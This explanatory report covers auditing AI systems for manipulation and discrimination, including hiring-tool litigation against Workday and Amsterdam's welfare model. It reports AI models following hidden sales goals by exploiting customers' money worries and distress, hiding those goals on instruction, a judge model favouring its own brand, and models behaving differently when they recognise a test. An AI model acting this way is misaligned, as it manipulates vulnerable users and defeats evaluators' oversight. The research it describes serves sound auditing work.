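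Judges may also have biases. In Kran and colleagues' study, the Gemini judge was more lenient than the other two judges about Gemini models' bias towards their own brand. *DarkPatterns-LLM* (Asif, 2025) tested how well GPT-4, Claude 3.5 and other older models recognised manipulative text. The models scored between 65% and 90%, and did worst on tactics that undermine people's autonomy, which are central to most definitions of manipulation.

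Akbulut and colleagues validated their judge only on policy conversations, so they reported no cue rates for finance or health. The cue rate is therefore unknown in finance, where the model was most persuasive.

The researchers also ran policy conversations with simulated participants. The judge found cues in 64.5% of responses when the model was told to use them and 22.3% when it had only a hidden goal. Both rates were more than twice those with real people, but the two conditions ranked in the same order. Simulated conversations may therefore be good enough for comparing versions of a system, but not for estimating how often its customers will encounter manipulation.

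### Does a system target vulnerable people?

A system that uses few manipulative cues on average can still direct most of them at vulnerable people. Akbulut and colleagues did not test for this, and they leave to future work the study of personalised techniques that exploit such people.

The closest test so far is in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026). In one of its 540 scenarios, an airline passenger asks a model whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher and mentions that money is very tight. Without further instructions, the model recommended the refund every time. When the researchers secretly told it to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher and said this was because the customer was short of money.

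Jiang and colleagues first asked each of 15 models which option it would recommend, then instructed it to sell the other. Each message came in two versions that differed by one sentence, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now" and "Money is not an issue for me right now". Two judge models decided whether the reply used the customer's situation to push the option. The researchers then calculated:

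targeting effect = (rate with goal − rate without goal, for vulnerable customers) − (rate with goal − rate without goal, for other customers)

Suppose the goal raises the rate from 2% to 20% for customers who are short of money, and from 2% to 9% for other customers. The targeting effect is then 18 − 7 = 11 percentage points. The second group matters because a model can also exploit their situation, for example by telling someone with plenty of money that they may as well buy the expensive option.

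Among nine open-weight models, the effect was 10.4 points for money worries and 6.7 points for distress. For the newest Gemini model tested, it was 21.6 and 19.4 points. The models exploited customers who said they knew little about the subject slightly less than those who said they knew a lot, and having nobody to talk to made no significant difference. A company can build a model that does not exploit customers' weaknesses in this way, since GPT-5.4-mini exploited money worries less often than financial security, and GPT-6.1 Sol hardly ever followed the sales instruction.

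When the researchers told the open-weight models to sound neutral and hide the goal, the replies stopped targeting distress but targeted money worries about as much as before. The study covers only one reply to each message. The judges also agreed less about whether a reply exploited the customer's situation (0.60 on the same kind of agreement scale) than about whether it pushed the option (0.85).

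Jiang and colleagues measured what the models wrote but did not test whether it influenced people. Evidence on who is more easily influenced is more limited. Sabour and colleagues excluded people whose health put them at risk of distress. In their financial scenarios, people with lower self-esteem were more likely to move to a harmful option. Unemployed people also seemed more likely to, but this result was not statistically significant.

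A system that knows about a user's weakness can adapt its message to it, so research on personalised persuasion is relevant here. The findings conflict: Jiang and colleagues cite one study in which GPT-4 debated more persuasively when it had personal information about its opponent, and another in which adapting political messages to the reader added little. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the findings differ partly because researchers define and carry out personalisation differently. Personalisation is not always manipulative, since explaining a pension differently to a 30-year-old and a 60-year-old may help both to decide.

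### A test that compares groups

None of these studies shows whether a chatbot pressures users more because of their age or disability, but an auditor could adapt Jiang and colleagues' design to find out. Suppose an insurer's chatbot is meant to sell an expensive policy. The auditor writes pairs of opening messages that differ only in the customer's age, which is 78 in one and 38 in the other. For disability, the auditor should test conditions such as deafness and memory problems separately.

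Keeping the rest of the conversation comparable is harder, because each reply affects what the customer writes next. The auditor can use the same prepared messages in both versions, but they will sometimes fit the system's replies badly. A language model playing the customer can adapt its messages, but if it is told that the customer is 78, it may write like a stereotype of a 78-year-old. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) cites Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025), who warn that language models that replace human participants can misrepresent identity groups and make their members seem too alike. The auditor can reduce this risk by adding the age to the opening message without showing it to the model that plays the customer.

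The judge that counts general cues such as false urgency should not be given the customer's age, which could bias it towards finding manipulation when the customer is older. A second judge, which is given the age, can then check whether the chatbot used it as a reason to buy. The auditor also has to decide beforehand which differences in treatment are acceptable. For example, the auditor could accept larger print for a customer with poor sight, because it helps them, but should reject a claim that the offer ends today because the customer is "not getting any younger".

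If p₁ and p₂ are the cue rates in the two groups, the number of responses needed from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level is about:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The auditor needs about 2,900 independent responses per group to detect a rise from 8.8%, the rate DeepMind found with only a hidden goal, to 11%. Responses from the same conversation are not independent, because a chatbot that uses one false deadline is likely to repeat it. With m responses per conversation and a correlation of ρ between them, the auditor has to multiply the required number of responses by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For five responses per conversation and a correlation of 0.2, the multiplier is 1.8, so each group needs about 5,200 responses from 1,040 conversations.

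Testing a version of the chatbot without the sales goal would show whether the goal causes the difference, but it would require a larger test. If cues appeared in 1.9% of responses for both age groups without the goal, the auditor would need about 3,500 independent responses for each of the four combinations of age and goal. Software makes a test of this size practical, and the auditor can repeat it after every update.

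A finding that older customers receive more cues would not show that the cues influence them more, or that the cues cause the significant harm required by the AI Act. Testing this takes an experiment with younger and older people, with a control group for each age group. Suppose that 20% of people in both age groups would choose the expensive policy without the chatbot, and that the chatbot raises this to 30% among younger people and 35% among older people. Detecting the five-point difference in its effect would take about 2,400 people in each of the four groups, or about 9,500 in total, which is almost as many as took part in all nine DeepMind studies.

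### Testing on people who might be harmed

Experiments that really harmed people would answer some of these questions better but would be unethical. Akbulut and colleagues therefore limited the stakes to small bonuses. An internal review board at Google DeepMind, chaired by independent academics, supervised their studies. Participants watched a video and passed a quiz about the deception before they finished. Sabour and colleagues used hypothetical decisions and explained the best choice to all participants afterwards.

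Consent is difficult because people who know that a chatbot may try to manipulate them will probably be more careful, so researchers often hide a study's purpose until the end. Explaining it afterwards may not be enough for someone the study has made anxious about money or health, and a person with memory problems may remember the chatbot's false claim but not the correction.

Excluding everyone who might be vulnerable protects the participants, but the results may then underestimate the harm to the people the test most needs to cover. Excluding all disabled people would also be unjustified, since many disabilities don't affect how easily someone is misled.

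Simulations can reduce the number of people exposed to possible manipulation. *SimAI* (2026) describes tests of three models in long conversations with 42 simulated vulnerable users. These tests would be difficult to repeat with real users. In other work, psychologists have played vulnerable users themselves. *SimAI* leaves open whether results from simulated users hold for real people, and answering that question requires at least some data from real conversations.

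An auditor could begin with simulations and exclude any chatbot that makes threats or encourages self-harm. The auditor could then invite older and disabled people who can give informed consent to join a very low-stakes study. The study could warn some participants about manipulative tactics and measure whether the warning helps them choose well. The chatbot could also recommend the better of two options, as in one of Greubel and colleagues' conditions, and the auditor could compare how often each group follows the advice. Nobody would receive a harmful recommendation, but people who follow good advice may still reject bad advice, so the result would be only indirect evidence of how easily the chatbot could mislead them.

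## Why can discrimination and manipulation go unnoticed after a system is deployed?

A test covers a system with particular settings, data and users, all of which can change once an organisation starts using it. The provider, the deployer and the people affected each hold only part of the evidence of any new problem. A rejected applicant may not know whether software scored her, and a customer manipulated by a chatbot may not notice the manipulation.

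### How use differs from the test

Customers can set up the same product in different ways. Workday, a US company that sells recruitment software, told a court in 2025 that its customers can switch features on or off and ignore the results. They can also have the software automatically reject applicants who give a particular answer, such as that they are unwilling to relocate. A provider that tests only the default settings has not tested every customer's setup.

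The applicants can change even if the tool does not. Suppose a tool selects 50% of people without a career gap and 20% of people with one, regardless of sex. In the provider's test data, 10% of women and 5% of men have a gap, so the tool selects 47% of women and 48.5% of men, an impact ratio of 0.97. An employer then uses it for a programme aimed at people returning to work, where 60% of the women and 20% of the men have a gap. The tool now selects 32% of women and 44% of men, a ratio of 0.73.

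Recruiters can also override the tool. If it advances 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women, an audit of its output finds no gap. But if recruiters then reinstate 20 of the rejected men and 5 of the rejected women, 70 men and 55 women advance, so the women's rate is 0.79 times the men's. Overrides could instead reduce a gap the tool caused. An auditor needs both the tool's result and the final decision for each applicant to tell these cases apart.

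Language models add another difference, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it.

### Who sees the advert

A hiring audit covers only people who applied, and advertising platforms influence who applies. An employer chooses an audience for a job advert, but the platform's software selects which members of that audience see it. The selection depends partly on who seems likely to click and partly on how much other advertisers will pay to reach the same people.

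Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Discrimination through optimization* by buying Facebook adverts for different jobs and targeting them all at the same audience. In the most extreme cases, the people who saw the adverts were 90% male for lumber industry jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs and about 75% Black for jobs at taxi companies.

Prices can have a similar effect. In *Algorithmic Bias?* (2019), Lambrecht and Tucker ran an advert for careers in science and technology that was meant to reach both sexes equally, but about 20% more men than women saw it. Young women cost more to reach because other advertisers were competing for their attention. Women who saw the advert were no less likely than men to click on it.

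Suppose a platform shows a job advert to 8,000 men and 2,000 women, and 10% of each group applies. If the employer's tool selects 20% of the men and 20% of the women who apply, the impact ratio is 1, but 160 of the 200 people selected are men. The women who never saw the advert have no rejection to complain about. Finding the disparity requires data on who saw the advert, which the platform has but the employer usually doesn't.

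### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

Amsterdam tested a model for bias and corrected it, but then found a different bias when it used the model on real applications. The city had wanted to avoid repeating earlier Dutch failures. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes one of these, a childcare benefits scandal in which an algorithm played a leading role. The authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of families of fraud, and the government resigned.

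Amsterdam's Smart Check model used 15 pieces of information to decide which applications for social assistance needed further investigation. The city explains in the Dutch government's algorithm register that it trained the model on historical data and that an employee checked the applications the model flagged. The city also consulted experts and asked for comments from people the system would affect, according to a Pulitzer Center feature.

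The main measure of bias in Amsterdam's welfare model was how often it wrongly flagged people in different groups. Mark reports in *Amsterdam's AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare* that the model left out sensitive characteristics but at first wrongly flagged migrants and men more often. The city then reweighted the training data.

| Stage | Result | What the city did next |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before correction | Bias against migrants and men | Reweighted the data |
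| Tests after correction | Early results that the pilot's manager considered promising | Tried the model on live applications |
| Live pilot | Bias against Dutch nationals and women | Abandoned the model |

Reweighting makes some past cases count more than others during training. Suppose the records contain 100 migrants, of whom 40 needed investigation, and 100 Dutch nationals, of whom 20 did. If each migrant who needed investigation counts as 0.75 of a case and each such Dutch national as 1.5, both groups have a weighted total of 30 cases that needed investigation. The developer also adjusts the weights of the other cases so that each group still adds up to 100. The model is then less likely to associate migrants with fraud.

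These weights depend on the old records, so they can correct too little or too much if later applicants differ from the people in those records. This may be why the bias in Amsterdam's system changed direction, although chance could also have contributed if the pilot included few people from some groups.

The pilot could not measure every kind of error. Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply, and a model flags 100 of each. Investigators find a problem with 30 of the women's applications and 50 of the men's, so the model has wrongly flagged 7% of all the women and 5% of all the men. But nobody has investigated the other 900 applications in each group, so the city does not know how many problems the model missed. It could investigate a random sample, but that would subject more people to investigation without any reason to suspect them.

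The city had also hoped for fewer investigations, but the pilot mostly led to more. The Rainforest Journalism Fund, which hosts an account of the project, reports that the city found the system neither fair nor effective.

Amsterdam discovered the new bias because it ran a pilot and compared groups. After a public records request, it also gave journalists several versions of the model and data on real applicants. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, however, Rotterdam had never run code to test whether its model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and France's social security agency had never audited its model for bias.

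### Why manipulation is harder to see

Each user of a chatbot normally sees only their own conversation. Suppose a lender's chatbot tells 2% of its customers about a deadline that does not exist. Those customers cannot see that the other 98% were not told this, and they may never find out that it was false. A customer who complains can provide only one conversation, which the lender can dismiss as a rare mistake.

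Testers can open their own accounts. If the chatbot showed the false deadline to customers at random, testers with 50 accounts would have a 64% chance of seeing it at least once, and testers with 149 accounts would have a 95% chance. But if it showed the deadline only to customers who had missed payments, testers whose accounts had no missed payments would never see it, however many accounts they opened.

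Even a complete set of conversations does not show what customers would have done if the system had no sales goal. To estimate that, the company would have to give a randomly chosen control group a version without the goal. Companies already run experiments like this to increase sales, so some may hold evidence of manipulation without having looked for it. Outsiders can't run these experiments because they can't assign a company's customers to different versions.

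Users may not keep copies of their conversations either. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) links to a report on *Emma Doe v. Google*, a lawsuit about a 13-year-old's use of the chatbot Gemini. The evidence comes from her school laptop's logs, which include Gemini's replies only where she pasted or repeated them. According to the complaint, Google is withholding the other replies.

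### Selective evidence and outside interference

An organisation under audit can give auditors selective evidence. Auditors can reduce this risk by choosing the sample themselves and checking it against records that the organisation produced for other purposes, such as application totals.

Third parties can also steer a system's decisions through the material they submit to it. A test that uses only trustworthy material will miss this, so the deployer also has to examine unusual decisions in live use.

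### Mobley v. Workday: is the vendor liable?

The best-known US lawsuit over AI hiring tools shows how hard it can be to get evidence from a system in use. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday in February 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) describes Derek Mobley's allegations. He said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software since 2017 and been rejected every time. One job was much like the work he was already doing for the employer as a contractor. He submitted another application at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later. His CV said he graduated in 1995 from Morehouse College, a historically Black college, which gave clues to his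 age and race.

Workday argued that US discrimination statutes don't cover it because they apply to employers and employment agencies, and it is only a software vendor. Judge Rita Lin agreed that Workday was not an employment agency, because Mobley had not shown that it finds workers for employers. But the statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agents. Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers let Workday's tools reject or advance candidates, so the company could be liable as their agent.

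Lin gave an example of the gap that this interpretation closes. A vendor might knowingly sell employers a tool that rejects all graduates of historically Black colleges, without telling them that it does so. The employers would not have intended to discriminate, so if the vendor were not liable, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination. But a vendor is not an agent in this sense if its software, like a spreadsheet, merely applies criteria that the employer has chosen.

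The judge dismissed the intentional discrimination claims but allowed the disparate impact claims to continue. At this stage she had to accept Mobley's factual allegations as true, so the ruling did not establish that Workday's tools had discriminated, or even that they had scored him.

Repeated rejections are limited evidence of discrimination by themselves. Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* that people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruitment software in 2024 and employers made more than 27 million offers, or about 7.6 per 100 applications. If every application had this chance of success, about one in 2,700 people who applied 100 times would get no offers. If the chance were 1%, about 37% would get none. A long run of rejections therefore suggests that an applicant's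 chances were below average, but the cause could be the software, the employers or the applicant's choice of jobs.

The rejection in the middle of the night suggests automation, but an employer's own rule could have triggered the email without any AI. Workday gives the example of a rule that rejects applicants who are unwilling to relocate.

### The age collective and the rulings of 2026

In May 2025, Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which people must opt in to join. The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) covers people aged 40 or over who have applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". A person meets that last condition if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened their application without recommending them,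 and either the employer received that result or Workday rejected the application automatically.

One of the tools at issue, Candidate Skills Match, compares an applicant's skills with those in the job advert and rates the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". A person with a low rating could belong to the collective even if a recruiter made the final decision. Workday objected that employers use its features differently and that applicants' qualifications vary. Lin replied that all the applicants share the question of whether the AI system disadvantages people over 40.

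Workday said that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software during the period, and that hundreds of millions of people might receive a notice. The 1.1 billion includes applications that no AI feature had scored, so it is not a count of rejections by AI. Provisional certification required little evidence. It only let the court notify people who might want to join the case, and Workday could later ask the judge to reverse it.

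New plaintiffs then joined the case and added claims of sex discrimination and claims under California law. Mealey's *Some AI Hiring Discrimination Claims Survive Dismissal Attempt* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the disparate-impact claims survived another attempt to dismiss them, but the plaintiffs had to revise some of the California and disability claims.

Lin ruled on the revised claims on 22 June 2026. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, explains that California's discrimination law can apply to applicants and jobs in other states because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. Under that law, Workday can be liable for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are liable.

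Lin also allowed a disability claim based on proxies. One plaintiff, who HR Dive reports has asthma and survived cancer, alleges that hiring tools can infer poor health from medical leave or from patterns that suggest treatment and recovery. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) gives gaps in employment as another example. Lin dismissed a new claim of discrimination against Asian Americans because the plaintiffs had not obtained permission to add it. For the same reason, she struck out the theory that Workday is liable as an employer that uses the tools to hire its own staff.

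### Were the applicants scored?

In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify class actions for race, sex, age and disability discrimination. On 10 November, Workday opposed the request and asked her to dissolve the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny summarises both filings. Workday argues that there is "no evidence" that its AI features scored, sorted, ranked or screened most of these people. It also says two companies built the three features at issue and trained them on different data, so the applicants did not all face the same system. A hearing on both requests is due on 9 March 2027.

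Applicants can hardly supply this evidence themselves. Workday itself argued in its 2025 brief that people had no way to determine whether it had denied them a recommendation. The missing evidence therefore does not show whether the AI scored them.

The plaintiffs had asked Workday for its customers' data on applicants. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled on 29 May 2026 that Workday did not have to hand over the data, because the company had no legal right to obtain it on demand (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*). Some of the customers had meanwhile told the plaintiffs to ask Workday.

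Beeler also held that lawyer-client confidentiality protected Workday's bias tests, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Workday says publicly that it rigorously tests its products to make sure they do not harm protected groups, but saying so outside court did not oblige it to disclose the tests. The ruling gives companies a reason to test, since they can look for problems without creating evidence for an opponent, but it also means the public cannot check the results. Workday did have to produce reports on the demographics of its own workforce, because it uses the same tools to hire.

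Data on age are missing too. In 2025, Lin thought graduation years and work histories could often serve as proxies for age. Workday now says that the data obtained for the case contain no ages, and that the plaintiffs' expert therefore did not analyse age and declined to give an opinion on causation.

Workday also points out that the plaintiffs described the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had enabled one of the features and at almost 500 that had not. This weakens the inference that the AI caused a rejection, but a small effect on many applicants would not show up in a few people's experiences.

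A better comparison would track selection rates before and after employers switch a feature on, alongside rates at employers without it. Suppose employers who switch it on advanced 20% of applicants over 40 and 25% of younger applicants before the change, and 14% and 24% after it. At employers without the feature, the rates fall from 20% to 19% for older applicants and from 25% to 24% for younger ones. If the rates would otherwise have changed equally at both kinds of employer, the feature has lowered the rate for older applicants by 5 percentage points and has not changed the rate for younger ones. This comparison requires data on employers' settings, applicants' ages and application outcomes, which no party in the dispute appears to have combined.

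### Ways to obtain evidence

Each way of investigating a system in use has a different weakness.

| Source of evidence | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Logs with group data | Selection rates in actual use, before and after changes | Organisations may not record the characteristic or may delete the logs |
| Test accounts | Whether changing one signal changes the response | Invented users may lack the history that triggers the behaviour |
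| Donated user data | What real people saw | People who donate may differ from other users |
| Rights to explanation | The reasons for one person's result | One explanation does not show how the system treats other people |
| Regulators' access | Internal records, without a lawsuit | Regulators need staff, expertise and a reason to look |
| Court disclosure | Records that a company would not publish | It is slow, and some evidence remains confidential or out of reach |

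Logs are the best evidence of discrimination if they contain the score, the final decision, the software version, the settings and the applicant's group. Under the EU's AI Act, deployers of high-risk systems will have to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months, but many discrimination claims take longer. The age discrimination collective action against Workday covers applications from more than six years ago.

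Donated conversations can reveal a manipulative tactic that nobody thought to test for, and test accounts can then be used to check what triggers it. Neither method shows how common the tactic is among all users unless the company also provides a random sample of conversations, with safeguards for privacy.

Explanations of automated decisions mostly help individuals and may not reveal discrimination against a group. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that people subject to an automated credit decision are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the company used their data. Colorado's new law will also require some explanations from January 2027. But if a lender tells a woman that it refused her credit because of a gap in employment, she still does not know whether gaps exclude more women than men. She can at least learn from an explanation that an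 automated system was involved, which many people who applied for jobs with Workday's customers never learnt.

A regulator can combine evidence from several companies without waiting for someone to sue. But a regulator that relies on complaints will miss problems that applicants cannot see, as New York's experience shows. Independent researchers have fewer powers. The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from the largest online platforms, which could help them study adverts, but they cannot use it to get data from an ordinary vendor of hiring software.

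### The trap in weekly tests

An employer might respond to these problems by comparing men's and women's selection rates every week. Like testing many groups at once, this produces false alarms. If the tool is even-handed, the chance of at least one in 52 independent tests at the 5% level is:

1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 0.93

The employer should expect two or three false alarms a year. Staff may start to ignore them, or change a tool that has nothing wrong with it.

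The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of tests. Each weekly test then has a threshold of about 0.1%, and the chance of any false alarm in the year is at most 5%. But the stricter threshold also makes real problems harder to find. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply each week, and the tool selects 50% of the men and 45% of the women. Each weekly test has only about a 1% chance of detecting the gap, and the chance that at least one of the year's 52 tests detects it is 43%. In the combined data for the whole year, the gap would be unmistakable (z = 7.2).

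The employer wants a warning before the year ends, so a sequential test, which accumulates evidence and allows for repeated checks, suits this task better than the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. The correction needs all the year's results because it ranks them together.

For example, the employer could submit paired CVs every week and, as in McNemar's test, count only the pairs in which one copy wins and the other loses. The employer starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 1.2 whenever the man's copy wins and by 0.8 whenever the woman's does:

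score = 1.2^(wins for the man's copy) × 0.8^(wins for the woman's copy)

These multipliers are suited to detecting a bias in which the man's copy wins 60% of such pairs, because 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 and 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. If the tool is even-handed, the two multipliers average 1, so the score does not tend to rise. A theorem by the mathematician Jean Ville then shows that the chance of the score ever reaching 20 is at most 5%, or one in 20, however often the employer checks. If the man's copy wins 90 of the first 150 pairs, the score is about 20.5 and the employer has good reason for alarm.

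The employer has to choose the multipliers and the threshold in advance. To look for bias against men as well, it can keep a second score with the multipliers reversed and raise both thresholds to 40. The employer also needs to monitor selection rates, since paired tests can miss indirect discrimination. Similar sequential tests exist for those rates.

After an alarm, the employer should check whether the software, its settings or the mix of applicants has changed, and rescore a sample of earlier applications with the current version. If the scores differ from the original ones, the software or its settings have changed. If they are the same, the employer should look at who is applying and how recruiters use the scores.
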